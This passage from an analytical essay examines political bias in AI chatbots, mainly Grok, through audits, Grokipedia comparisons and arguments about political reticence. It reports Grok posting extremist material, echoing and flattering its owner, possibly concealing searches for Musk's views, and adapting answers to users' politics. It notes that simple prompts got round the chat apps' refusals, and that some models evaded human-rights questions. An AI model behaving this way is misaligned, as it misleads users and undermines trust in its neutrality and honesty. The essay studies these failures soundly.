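where the sum runs over the possible search results *r*. The weights θ appear in both factors, since they influence which results the model collects and what it makes of them. Grok looked more often for candidates' positions on immigration, taxes, energy and crime, while GPT looked for health care and abortion. A voter who cares most about crime may well end up with a different candidate from one who cares most about health care, even if both read accurate sources. In Сизов (2026), *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів*, Parikh describes this as an implicit set of values that could also slant answers to less direct questions, such as which issues matter most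 in an election.

Grok's searches were fairer than GPT's in that Grok more often looked up both candidates, whereas GPT sometimes researched the Democrat and neglected the Republican. Grok was also more likely than GPT to pick the Democrat when the Republican had a serious scandal.

The big test without search changed two things at once, because Convovo also supplied the names and parties. The party labels might have made Grok more likely to treat the question as partisan and refuse. Running the test with the same list and search on would show how much the labels mattered. Giving Grok the pages that GPT found, and GPT the pages that Grok found, would be even more informative. If Grok then mostly picked Democrats, its choice of sources would be responsible for most of the lean.

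Convovo wrote no system prompt, but each request to Grok still contained about 1,240 extra tokens (the word fragments that language models process) that the researchers could neither see nor remove. That is enough for several hundred words of instructions. *Begeek* raises the possibility of hidden political guidance, but some or all of the text could instead describe how to use the search tool. If any of it does concern politics, even an API test with no prompt does not test Grok's weights alone.

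Search also helps reconcile Convovo's result with the Post's. Grok's three picks without search were all Democrats, and Schaul describes no web search in his test, where Grok leaned left more often than right. The evidence is thin, since three picks is a tiny sample and the tests used different models, Grok 4.3 and the later Grok 4.7. Still, both results fit a model that leans somewhat left from its training and shifts right when it searches.

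### When the voter supplies the values

Information about the voter changes the result again. *LLMs as voting advice machines* gave models descriptions of voters, such as one who is socially and economically liberal, and asked for a recommendation. Grok 4.1 Fast refused in 6.7 per cent of cases, less than any other model, while Gemini 3 Flash refused in 91.7 per cent. Grok recommended Democrats in 45.0 per cent of cases and Republicans in 48.3 per cent.

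A model that matches candidates to a balanced set of voters should produce a nearly even split. Such matching is consistent with political reticence, but Convovo's prompt gave the models no values to match, so they had to refuse or use their own. A low refusal rate is therefore a good sign in the voter-matching test but a bad one in Convovo's.

An earlier anecdote also suggests that the set-up affects which side Grok takes. In November 2025 the conservative site PJ Media gave Grok images of sample ballots and published the result as *Grok Recommends Voting Democrat When Given Sample Ballots* (2025). One reporter's experience with an older version is weak evidence, but anyone who had read only the Convovo headlines would not have expected this result.

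### Chat apps and personal accounts

The ChatGPT and Grok apps both refused to name a candidate when asked Convovo's question. OpenAI told reporters that the API test did not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. Parikh replied that simple prompts had got round the apps' refusals and the recommendations then largely matched the earlier ones. So the apps added a layer of restraint to models that would still recommend a candidate. That layer protects people who ask in the ordinary way, but software that other companies build on the API may not have it.

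*What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from the Algorithms+Elections Project at Princeton, tested ordinary use directly. Just before the election, the project recruited 160 Americans in five states with competitive Senate races. Participants installed a browser extension that put political questions to ChatGPT through their own accounts. The extension asked each question twice with ChatGPT's memory of past conversations on and twice with it off.

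ChatGPT gave an outright recommendation in 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, whereas OpenAI's model had named somebody 78 per cent of the time in Convovo's test. The Princeton questions were easier to answer without picking anyone, because they gave a priority ("I care most about my cost of living") and didn't forbid hedging. ChatGPT's own instructions and safeguards presumably also account for part of the gap.

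Grok made both recommendations with memory on. In one, it advised a Michigan Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy to vote for the Democratic candidate. It had given the same person a neutral answer with memory off.

The wider effect of memory was small. Two AI judges scored the slant of each answer from −3 for the Democrats to +3 for the Republicans, without knowing which answers had used memory. Because ChatGPT's answers vary even under the same setting, the researchers compared the gap between memory-on and memory-off answers with the gap between two answers under the same setting. Memory widened the gap by about a tenth of a point. On average, it moved answers towards the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations, mostly by changing what the answers emphasised.

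No single user would notice a shift that small, but it could matter in total if it reached millions of people. The group calls its analysis preliminary and says the numbers may change. The finding also qualifies Timoneda's, since accommodation looks much weaker in real accounts than with scripted users who state their politics over several messages, at least for ChatGPT and on these questions. Nobody seems to have published a comparable audit of Grok users' accounts, so it is unclear how far Grok's stronger accommodation through the API carries over to the app.

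### Grokipedia and the test for Musk's influence

Grok's model also reaches readers who haven't asked it anything, because it wrote the articles in Grokipedia, which xAI launched in October 2025 as a less biased alternative to Wikipedia. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, November 2026) compared the two encyclopedias' biographies of 1,614 Democratic and Republican politicians.

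They ran every sentence through a classifier that estimates whether the sentence's author supports conservatives or liberals. An article's lean is the average probability for conservatives minus the average for liberals. For example, Wikipedia reports that Mike DeWine, the governor of Ohio, signed a bill restricting abortion. Grokipedia adds that he is a "longstanding pro-life advocate", which raises the estimated probability that the author supports conservatives from almost 0 to almost 1.

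In an earlier snapshot from February, 89 per cent of Republicans' biographies leaned further right on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia. Among Democrats the figure was 53 per cent, and the average shift was close to zero. That looks like favouritism towards Republicans, but Koch and Posztos found that a politician's ideology explained much of the difference. For 1,022 members and former members of Congress they had a score, *x*, based on voting records, which runs from about −1 for the most liberal to 1 for the most conservative. The shift from Wikipedia to Grokipedia was roughly

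shift = 0.067 + 0.227*x*

An article's lean rises with its subject's ideology about twice as steeply on Grokipedia as on Wikipedia. The article on a Republican with an ideology score of 0.5 moves right by 0.18, and the article on a Democrat at −0.5 moves left by about 0.05. Koch and Posztos suggest that the model may be writing about each politician in the voice of that politician's supporters. This resembles accommodation, except that the model adapts to the article's subject instead of the user.

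They conclude that Grokipedia stretches the spectrum and does not favour a party. The constant in the equation is a reason to qualify that. A pure stretch would leave a politician at the exact centre where Wikipedia had put them, but Grokipedia moves that politician 0.067 to the right. The comparison is only with Wikipedia, so it can't show which encyclopedia is off centre. The classifier also can't fully separate taking a politician's side from describing their views, and longer descriptions of conservative views could produce some of the same pattern.

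Koch and Posztos also tested whether Grokipedia favoured the candidates Musk backed. His political group, America PAC, spent at least $100,000 in races involving 27 of the Republicans. If Grokipedia were helping them, their biographies should have moved further right than those of other Republicans in hard-fought races. The backed candidates' biographies moved right by 0.172, compared with 0.156 for 31 Republicans in similar races without his money. The difference of 0.016 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.039 to 0.072) could easily be chance. Grokipedia also had not edited the backed candidates' articles more often during the campaign.

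The test covers so few politicians that it could have missed slight favouritism, but it rules out an extra shift more than half as large as the one other Republicans receive. It also compares Republicans only with other Republicans. If Musk's views had influenced how the model writes about the whole party, both groups would have moved together and the test would not have detected it.

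## Arguments for and against giving up reticence, tested on this case

Commentators have drawn opposite lessons from Grok. Some say a chatbot should keep its opinions to itself, either because Grok's opinions led to hatred or because they turned out to be its owner's. Others think the problem is claiming to be neutral, since that can hide unwelcome facts or a political bias. They would prefer more candid models or a wider range of them.

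### The argument from harm

1. In July 2025 xAI gave up political reticence.
2. Grok posted extremist material because xAI had done so.
3. Other companies' models would probably do something similar.
4. So other developers should keep reticence.

Mike Masnick made a version of the causal claim on the technology blog Techdirt on 9 July 2025. In *Grok Becomes ‘MechaHitler,’ Twitter Becomes X*, he wrote that two lines in the published prompt, one permitting politically incorrect claims and one presuming media bias, had "likely contributed" to the posts. Jezebel's *Grok’s Nazi Turn Was a Feature, Not a Bug* went further and called the posts symptoms of an "ideological rot" in Musk's whole project. Neither article defends reticence, but anyone who uses the July posts to defend it needs a causal claim like theirs.

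xAI's written policy kept the core of reticence, since its published line covered only claims that evidence can support. Masnick replies that the wording does little to settle the matter when one company decides what counts as "biased media" or "well substantiated". Grok also sometimes gave opinions as if it were allowed to, as when it told a user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental". So Grok was not reliably reticent that month, but that is not enough to support the argument's conclusion, which is about which policy to adopt. xAI's written policy was closer to reticence than Grok's behaviour was.

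The causal step is weaker, because the instructions xAI had not published fit the 16 hours of posts better than the published line does. Masnick wrote his first article before xAI disclosed them. His second, *Twitter Is Dead, X Is Elon's Personal Propaganda Platform* (2025), quotes a news report that the old instructions also told the bot to be "maximally based". "Based" is slang for being true to oneself, and the far right uses it to praise remarks that defy "woke" opinion. A developer could give up reticence without the instruction to adopt this attitude or the one to imitate a thread's tone.

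Musk provided some of the best evidence for the causal step. On the weekend after the posts, a user complained that the latest Grok accepted that people are causing climate change, that Derek Chauvin killed George Floyd, and that the far right commits more political violence than the left. According to Techdirt, Musk replied that he was trying to make Grok less of a "woke libtard cuck", but that it then turned into "mechahitler" too easily. If he was right, pushing Grok away from the left made extremism more likely, whichever line triggered the posts on 8 July. That is plausible, since a model learns from text in which people who reject mainstream sources sometimes go on to say bigoted things.

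But Musk was describing a change in Grok's political stance, whereas reticence is about whether a model gives its verdicts on political questions. A developer who pushed a model to the right while telling it to withhold its verdicts would run much the same risk.

Mowshowitz, in *No, Grok, No*, distinguishes the July posts from answers that are merely "a bit politically biased". He sees them as the third and worst in a series, after the instruction protecting Musk and Trump and the "white genocide" replies, and writes that "three (escalating) times is enemy action". Three incidents in five months suggest a lasting problem at xAI. The incidents had little in common politically, but each involved a change to Grok's instructions that nobody had checked properly.

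Other models have also taken sides without anything similar happening. GPT-5.5 gave a position on abortion in 93 per cent of its answers in Timoneda's test and still condemned Nazism. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 answered 200 questions adapted from Reddit posts, many of them politically charged, once from each side. Even people on the opposing side approved of those answers at an average of just under 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, presumably far more than they would have approved of Grok's posts about Hitler. GPT-5.4 was arguing as instructed rather than giving its own opinion, but one-sided political writing evidently does not have to be extremist.

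The July posts therefore support a different rule, that developers, including those who believe in reticence, should test a bot on hostile threads before telling it to be bold or to match the mood of a crowd.

### The argument from capture

1. A model that voices opinions on questions of value has to get them from somewhere.
2. Its owner's opinions are the nearest, because the owner controls the training, the prompt and the search tools.
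3. Owners will use that control to promote their own views.
4. So a model told to have opinions will tend to spread its owner's.

Masnick's main argument is that a person who controls an AI system's settings "almost inevitably will" adjust them to suit himself, and he calls Grok's searches for Musk's posts the "smoking gun". He fears that users will gradually come to see one man's outlook as reasonable because it comes from a source they treat as an authority, though he doesn't expect a chatbot to turn them into Nazis.

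Masnick also cites the security researcher Marcus Hutchins, who found that Grok tried to hide the searches. Masnick calls this "deliberate deception", but that is hard to reconcile with the fact that people discovered the searches because the app listed them on the screen. His claim that most users probably didn't know about them is more convincing.

One objection is that a reticent model also has to get its judgments from somewhere. *Large Language Models as Political Actors*, a philosophical article, treats political bias as the result of values built into a model rather than a technical flaw. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that neutrality favours values such as tolerance and civility, that a moderate view is still a political view, and that staying out of a dispute can help the stronger side. If they are right, owners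 can slant a reticent model as well.

Their answer comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". A model that sets out both sides of the abortion debate still has to choose which arguments to include, and an owner could influence that choice. But a reader can notice a missing argument, and a tester can check whether the model treats both sides with the same care. A one-word answer such as "Israel" gives them much less to examine. Reticence gives an owner fewer ways to influence the user, which is a reason to prefer it even if it can't remove the influence.

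A model that gives political opinions does not always repeat its owner's. In May 2025 Platformer noted that Grok had often contradicted Musk, including on immigration and transgender issues. Most of a model's training text was written by people other than its owner. xAI's account of why Grok searched for Musk's views suggests that an owner's views matter most when a model is asked for an opinion it doesn't have.

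xAI changed the prompt within a week, which might suggest that capture is a minor fault and easy to repair. But the fix closed only one route by which Musk's views could reach Grok's answers. It could not remove a preference from the weights, and by November the @grok bot was flattering Musk.

Masnick's "almost inevitably" is still too strong. A company that wants customers in both parties has a reason not to preach to them. Finke and Casper studied how models describe company scandals and found no measurable favouritism at Google, Meta or Alibaba. They found some at OpenAI and Anthropic, which both ask their models to be reticent, so professing reticence doesn't rule out capture. The study is only indirect evidence about politics, because a company has a much more obvious interest in how a model describes its scandals than in what the model says about abortion.

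### Vance's speech and Molloy's reply

On 1 December 2026, Vice President JD Vance made his own version of the capture argument in a speech at Samford University in Alabama. He presented political bias in AI models as a threat to free speech, according to Zimmermann's *Vance warns of political bias in AI models* (2026). The speech was about the Republican Party's future after what PBS News' *Vance tells GOP to 'stop licking our wounds' after losses* (2026) called its "historic defeat" in the midterm elections.

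webindia123's *US VP Vance accuses AI developers of pushing "extremely" progressive, secular views* (2026) quotes him at length. Vance said that "with the possible exception of Elon Musk", the creators of virtually every powerful model were extremely secular and extremely progressive. Without accountability to the American people, they would "embed their worldview into every search, every chat". The question to ask about these machines, he said, was "who do they answer to?" Masnick had been asking much the same thing about Musk.

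Vance was too quick to infer what models write from what their developers believe. Studies find that most commercial models lean liberal, but Neuman, Coleman and colleagues (2025) began their investigation of seven leading models by noting that the causes were still unclear. These could include developers' politics and the books, newspapers and websites that competing companies all use for training.

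Grok is a good test of Vance's explanation because its owner, Musk, is the one he exempted. If models simply absorbed their makers' politics, Grok should lean right on most subjects. In the Washington Post's test, it gave wholly left-leaning answers more often than wholly right-leaning ones, even though Musk had been complaining publicly about the problem for more than a year. Something other than Musk's beliefs must have been pushing it left.

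As his example, Vance said Claude had rewritten a homeowner's security system so that it couldn't report an intruder's race or gender. Even if this happened as he described, Claude was making a decision about software, not answering a political question. Political beliefs at Anthropic could have caused it, but so could a privacy rule or an ordinary mistake, and one case isn't enough to tell which.

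Vance also said that "the robot is trying to take away our right to free speech". A chatbot that filters information doesn't stop people from speaking, though it can leave them misinformed, which is a serious complaint. The First Amendment restrains the government, and Fisher and colleagues point out that it also protects companies' speech. A law that told developers which political views their models may express could therefore violate the right he promised to defend.

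Four days later, the journalist Parker Molloy objected in *The New Republic* that Vance had made a possible exception for "the one guy who's been caught doing it" (Molloy 2026, *The Right's "Liberal Bias" Con Is Alive and Well*). Read strictly, Vance exempted Musk only from the description "secular and progressive", not from the charge of embedding his views in a model. But Vance's warning was about owners who answer to nobody, and Musk's politics don't make him more accountable than the others. Vance would have had a stronger argument if he had used Grok as his example.

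The word "caught" fits some parts of the record better than others. xAI wrote the instructions that moved many of Grok's political answers to the right in the New York Times's tests. But it blamed an employee for the line that protected Musk and Trump, and nobody seems to have told Grok to search for Musk's opinions.

Molloy's headline calls the complaint about liberal bias a "con". If that means the bias doesn't exist, the study by Stray and colleagues is evidence against it, since the ordinary answers of GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama all pleased liberals more than conservatives. Vance's speech is a fair example if "con" means that politicians object only to the bias they dislike. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable* finds merit in both conservatives' complaints about biased chatbots and liberals' complaints about how close Silicon Valley executives have become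 to the Trump administration.

### The argument from candour

1. It is dishonest to withhold a true claim because people would dislike it.
2. Reticent models withhold such claims.
3. They also hide their political leanings, and an open lean does less harm than a hidden one.
4. So developers should give up reticence.

Musk has argued along these lines since 2022, when he equated training AI to be woke with training it to lie. The computer scientist Jonathan Stray, who led the approval study, makes a more careful argument for part of this view. He says in *The AI changed my mind. Should it?* that a model designed never to influence anyone's politics "would lie to try to prevent you from changing your mind". If someone supports a policy because of a false statistic, correcting the statistic may well change their mind, so a model with no influence at all would have to leave the error uncorrected.

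Reticence doesn't require that, because an assistant can withhold its verdict and still give the evidence that might lead someone to one. After reading Gemini's answer about the minimum wage, a participant in Stray's study wrote, "I didn't think of it that way before." An assistant can change someone's mind by raising a consideration they had missed, without telling them what to conclude.

Silence isn't always dishonest. A doctor who doesn't tell her patients how to vote isn't deceiving them, because they know she has left the subject out. Silence misleads when the listener assumes nothing important is missing, as a user would after reading a summary of the evidence on crime. A reticent model still has to report that evidence in full, so the charge of dishonesty doesn't apply to it.

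That answers most of the candour argument. The three claims the user complained about to Musk were all factual, and a reticent model should have made them too. Musk responded with a facepalm emoji and described his difficulties in adjusting Grok. Techdirt concludes that he regards factual accuracy as "woke", which reads a great deal into a short post. Still, he treated the answers as something to fix, whereas a developer committed to candour would have defended them.

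In *The Road to MechaHitler*, the economist Paul Krugman argues that conservatives often mistake candour for bias. He says language models usually do a fair job of summarising expert opinion on subjects such as climate and economic policy, but Republicans regard the summaries as left-wing because their own positions contradict the experts.

This may explain some of the lean on factual questions, but it can't explain everything researchers have found. Stray and colleagues chose questions of value, asking, for instance, whether people favoured carbon taxes rather than whether the climate was changing. Liberals still liked most models' answers better. Expert knowledge can inform a debate about guns or abortion, but it can't settle how to weigh a right against a risk, so reporting the facts can't justify a model's lean on those questions.

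The candour argument gets better support from developers' attempts to train for caution. Fisher and colleagues turned 48 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into opinion questions. They thought a model should simply affirm such rights. GPT-4o answered directly 64.6 per cent of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet offered a range of viewpoints in 68.8 per cent of its answers and avoided the question in another 16.7 per cent. Since the Declaration covers such things as slavery and torture, a model shouldn't respond to these questions with a range of viewpoints.

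Those models are now old, and GPT-4o itself sorted the answers into categories, and it agreed with human checkers only about three-quarters of the time. The result is still a warning that a model can learn to avoid subjects when its developers wanted it only to avoid taking sides. A developer can correct this by spelling out the exceptions, as OpenAI did for genocide and slavery, and testing whether the model follows them, but not by giving the model opinions on abortion.

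The claim about open and hidden leanings is harder to assess. The writer Max Read, whom Platformer quotes, thought Musk's clumsy interventions might have a useful side effect. Once people understand that someone controls an AI, they should regard it with "the same suspicion" as "any newspaper or cable channel". But suspicion may not be enough. Fisher and colleagues cite research in which biased models influenced the political decisions even of people who knew about the bias.

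The Grok case can't settle this question, because xAI never declared a political lean. It described the model as neutral and truth-seeking, so users who got a slanted answer had no more warning than they would have had from ChatGPT.

### The argument from pluralism

1. No model can be completely neutral.
2. When every company claims neutrality, users can't easily see or allow for the bias. If companies declared different leanings, users could compare them.
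3. Users would choose and compare well enough to be better informed.
4. So openly partisan models from competing firms are better than one professed neutrality.

This idea is much older than chatbots. In a 1919 opinion, the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes defended free speech on the ground that the best ideas win in open competition. Fisher and colleagues apply this to AI under the name "neutrality through diversity", as one of eight ways to approximate neutrality. If *M*ᵢ(*x*) is the answer of model *i* to a question *x*, a collection of *n* models counts as diverse when

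Var({*M*ᵢ(*x*)}) > *k*

for some threshold *k*. Each model can be as partisan as a party newspaper, provided that the answers differ enough.

Variance in the formula rises when models give different answers about abortion, but it also rises when one of them produces Holocaust denial. Diversity is useful on questions of value but mostly harmful on settled questions of fact, so a pluralist needs every model to report the evidence candidly, whatever its politics. Fisher and colleagues themselves warn that diversity could help unsafe systems that spread misinformation.

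The formula also gives every model equal weight, however many people use it. Suppose four models score −0.3 on a scale where negative numbers are left-wing, and a fifth scores 0.9. The average across the five is −0.06, close to the centre. But if only 5 per cent of users choose the fifth model, the average weighted by users is −0.24. A market can therefore offer a range of views while most people hear the same one, which is the problem of scale that makes developers cautious.

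Stray and colleagues, by contrast, would rather have one source that everyone trusts than several that hostile groups each trust separately. Tijl De Bie had told Dolan that people disagree about what "neutral" means on any given issue. Stray and colleagues use that disagreement by asking people on each side what they think of an answer.

Let *s*₁(*x*, *y*) and *s*₂(*x*, *y*) be the two sides' approval of answer *y* to question *x*. The researchers first keep only the answers that can't be replaced by one that pleases one side more without pleasing the other less. Economists call this set the Pareto frontier, written P(*x*). The neutral answer is the one in that set with the smallest gap between the sides:

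*y*\* = argmin |*s*₁(*x*, *y*) − *s*₂(*x*, *y*)|, where *y* is in P(*x*)

They relate this definition to several philosophers. John Stuart Mill wanted people to meet opposing views in their most persuasive form, Jürgen Habermas wanted citizens to take part in politics as equals, and John Rawls wanted people to choose principles without knowing what position in society they would hold.

To apply it, they recruited 7,434 Americans. Participants stated their own positions on four of 20 issues, such as abortion and immigration, then rated one answer on each without knowing which model had written it. The balanced answers had a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence that acknowledged reasonable disagreement.

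| Answer | Approval from the conservative side | Approval from the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |

Grok's default answers had almost no overall lean, but both sides' approval of the balanced answers was 0.08 higher. A model can easily get equal approval by annoying everyone, so the definition also requires the answer to be on the frontier. Grok 4.1, the version in the study, reached the frontier on 5 per cent of issues, compared with 85 per cent for the balanced answers.

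Grok's balanced average also hides leanings in both directions, a problem with middling scores that *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* points out. Grok's answers appealed more to liberals on abortion, affirmative action and universal basic income, and more to conservatives on deportation, transgender athletes and taxing the wealthy. Some people did like Grok's manner. One participant praised an answer on gun control because it stated its position immediately, without trying to "sugar-coat it".

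Balanced answers lost less than 10 per cent of the approval that people gave to answers from their own side, which weakens the case for partisan models. The loss was larger on some issues, at 26 per cent for conservatives on abortion and 14 per cent for liberals on shifting money from the police to social services. One participant, reading a balanced answer about school vouchers, objected that there were "not two sides" to the question. People who feel this way have a reason to look for a partisan model, and a rule that every popular chatbot must be neutral would leave them dissatisfied.

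Approval from both sides is also an unreliable sign of truth, because both might like a flattering falsehood. Stray and colleagues avoid most of this problem by leaving out factual disputes. They suggest that having to satisfy opponents would encourage accuracy, but they have not tested this idea.

### Whether users would choose well

The pluralist argument depends heavily on how people choose. *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* cites research in which people preferred chatbots that shared their politics, even though those chatbots left them less informed. In the writer's own research with Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer, Democrats preferred left-wing answers to right-wing ones and Republicans the reverse, but both liked neutral answers most. In the Stray study, by contrast, answers from a person's own side did slightly better than balanced ones.

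Those results come partly from people rating single answers. Someone who talks to a chatbot every day may come to prefer one that agrees with them, even if they would choose a neutral one in a survey. The Prindle Institute for Ethics argues that people who rely on tools like Grok may also lose some of their ability to research and judge for themselves. If so, they will be the least likely to compare several models, even though they need to most.

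Masnick's solution is to let users choose their own values, sources and filters, preferably with open models that no single company controls. A commenter called Arianity objected under his first article that this amounts to "bringing your own bias". The commenter pointed out that people could already choose other chatbots, and many trusted Grok anyway.

Fisher and colleagues call a system that mirrors each user's politics "reflectively neutral", and they acknowledge that it could reinforce what people already believe. The @grok bot's old instruction to reflect a thread was a crude version of this. Under Masnick's proposal, someone who picked a conservative setting would know why the answers sounded conservative, but someone who tagged @grok in an angry thread hadn't asked it to be angry.

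Any version of pluralism requires users to know which way a model leans. Fisher and colleagues propose a "Political Nutrition Label", modelled on food labels. It would report economic and social leanings separately, describe the training data and the people who built the model, and come in different versions for different countries. Separate scores would have been useful for Grok in July 2025, when xAI's prompts moved many economic answers to the right and many social answers to the left. But that summer a label could have gone out of date in days. It would need a date and a new test whenever the company changed the prompt, and since November 2025 the public record hasn't shown when that happens.

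The companies currently compete over who is neutral rather than over which viewpoint to offer. Musk has advertised Grok as the most "based" chatbot, but Platformer reported that he also shared research placing it closer to the political centre than its rivals. Stray and colleagues prefer shared sources but don't think every model should be neutral. They note that a mediator with close ties to one side of a conflict can sometimes succeed, and suggest studying whether an AI could win broad trust while openly holding a particular view. Such a study would need a developer willing to state its model's politics.
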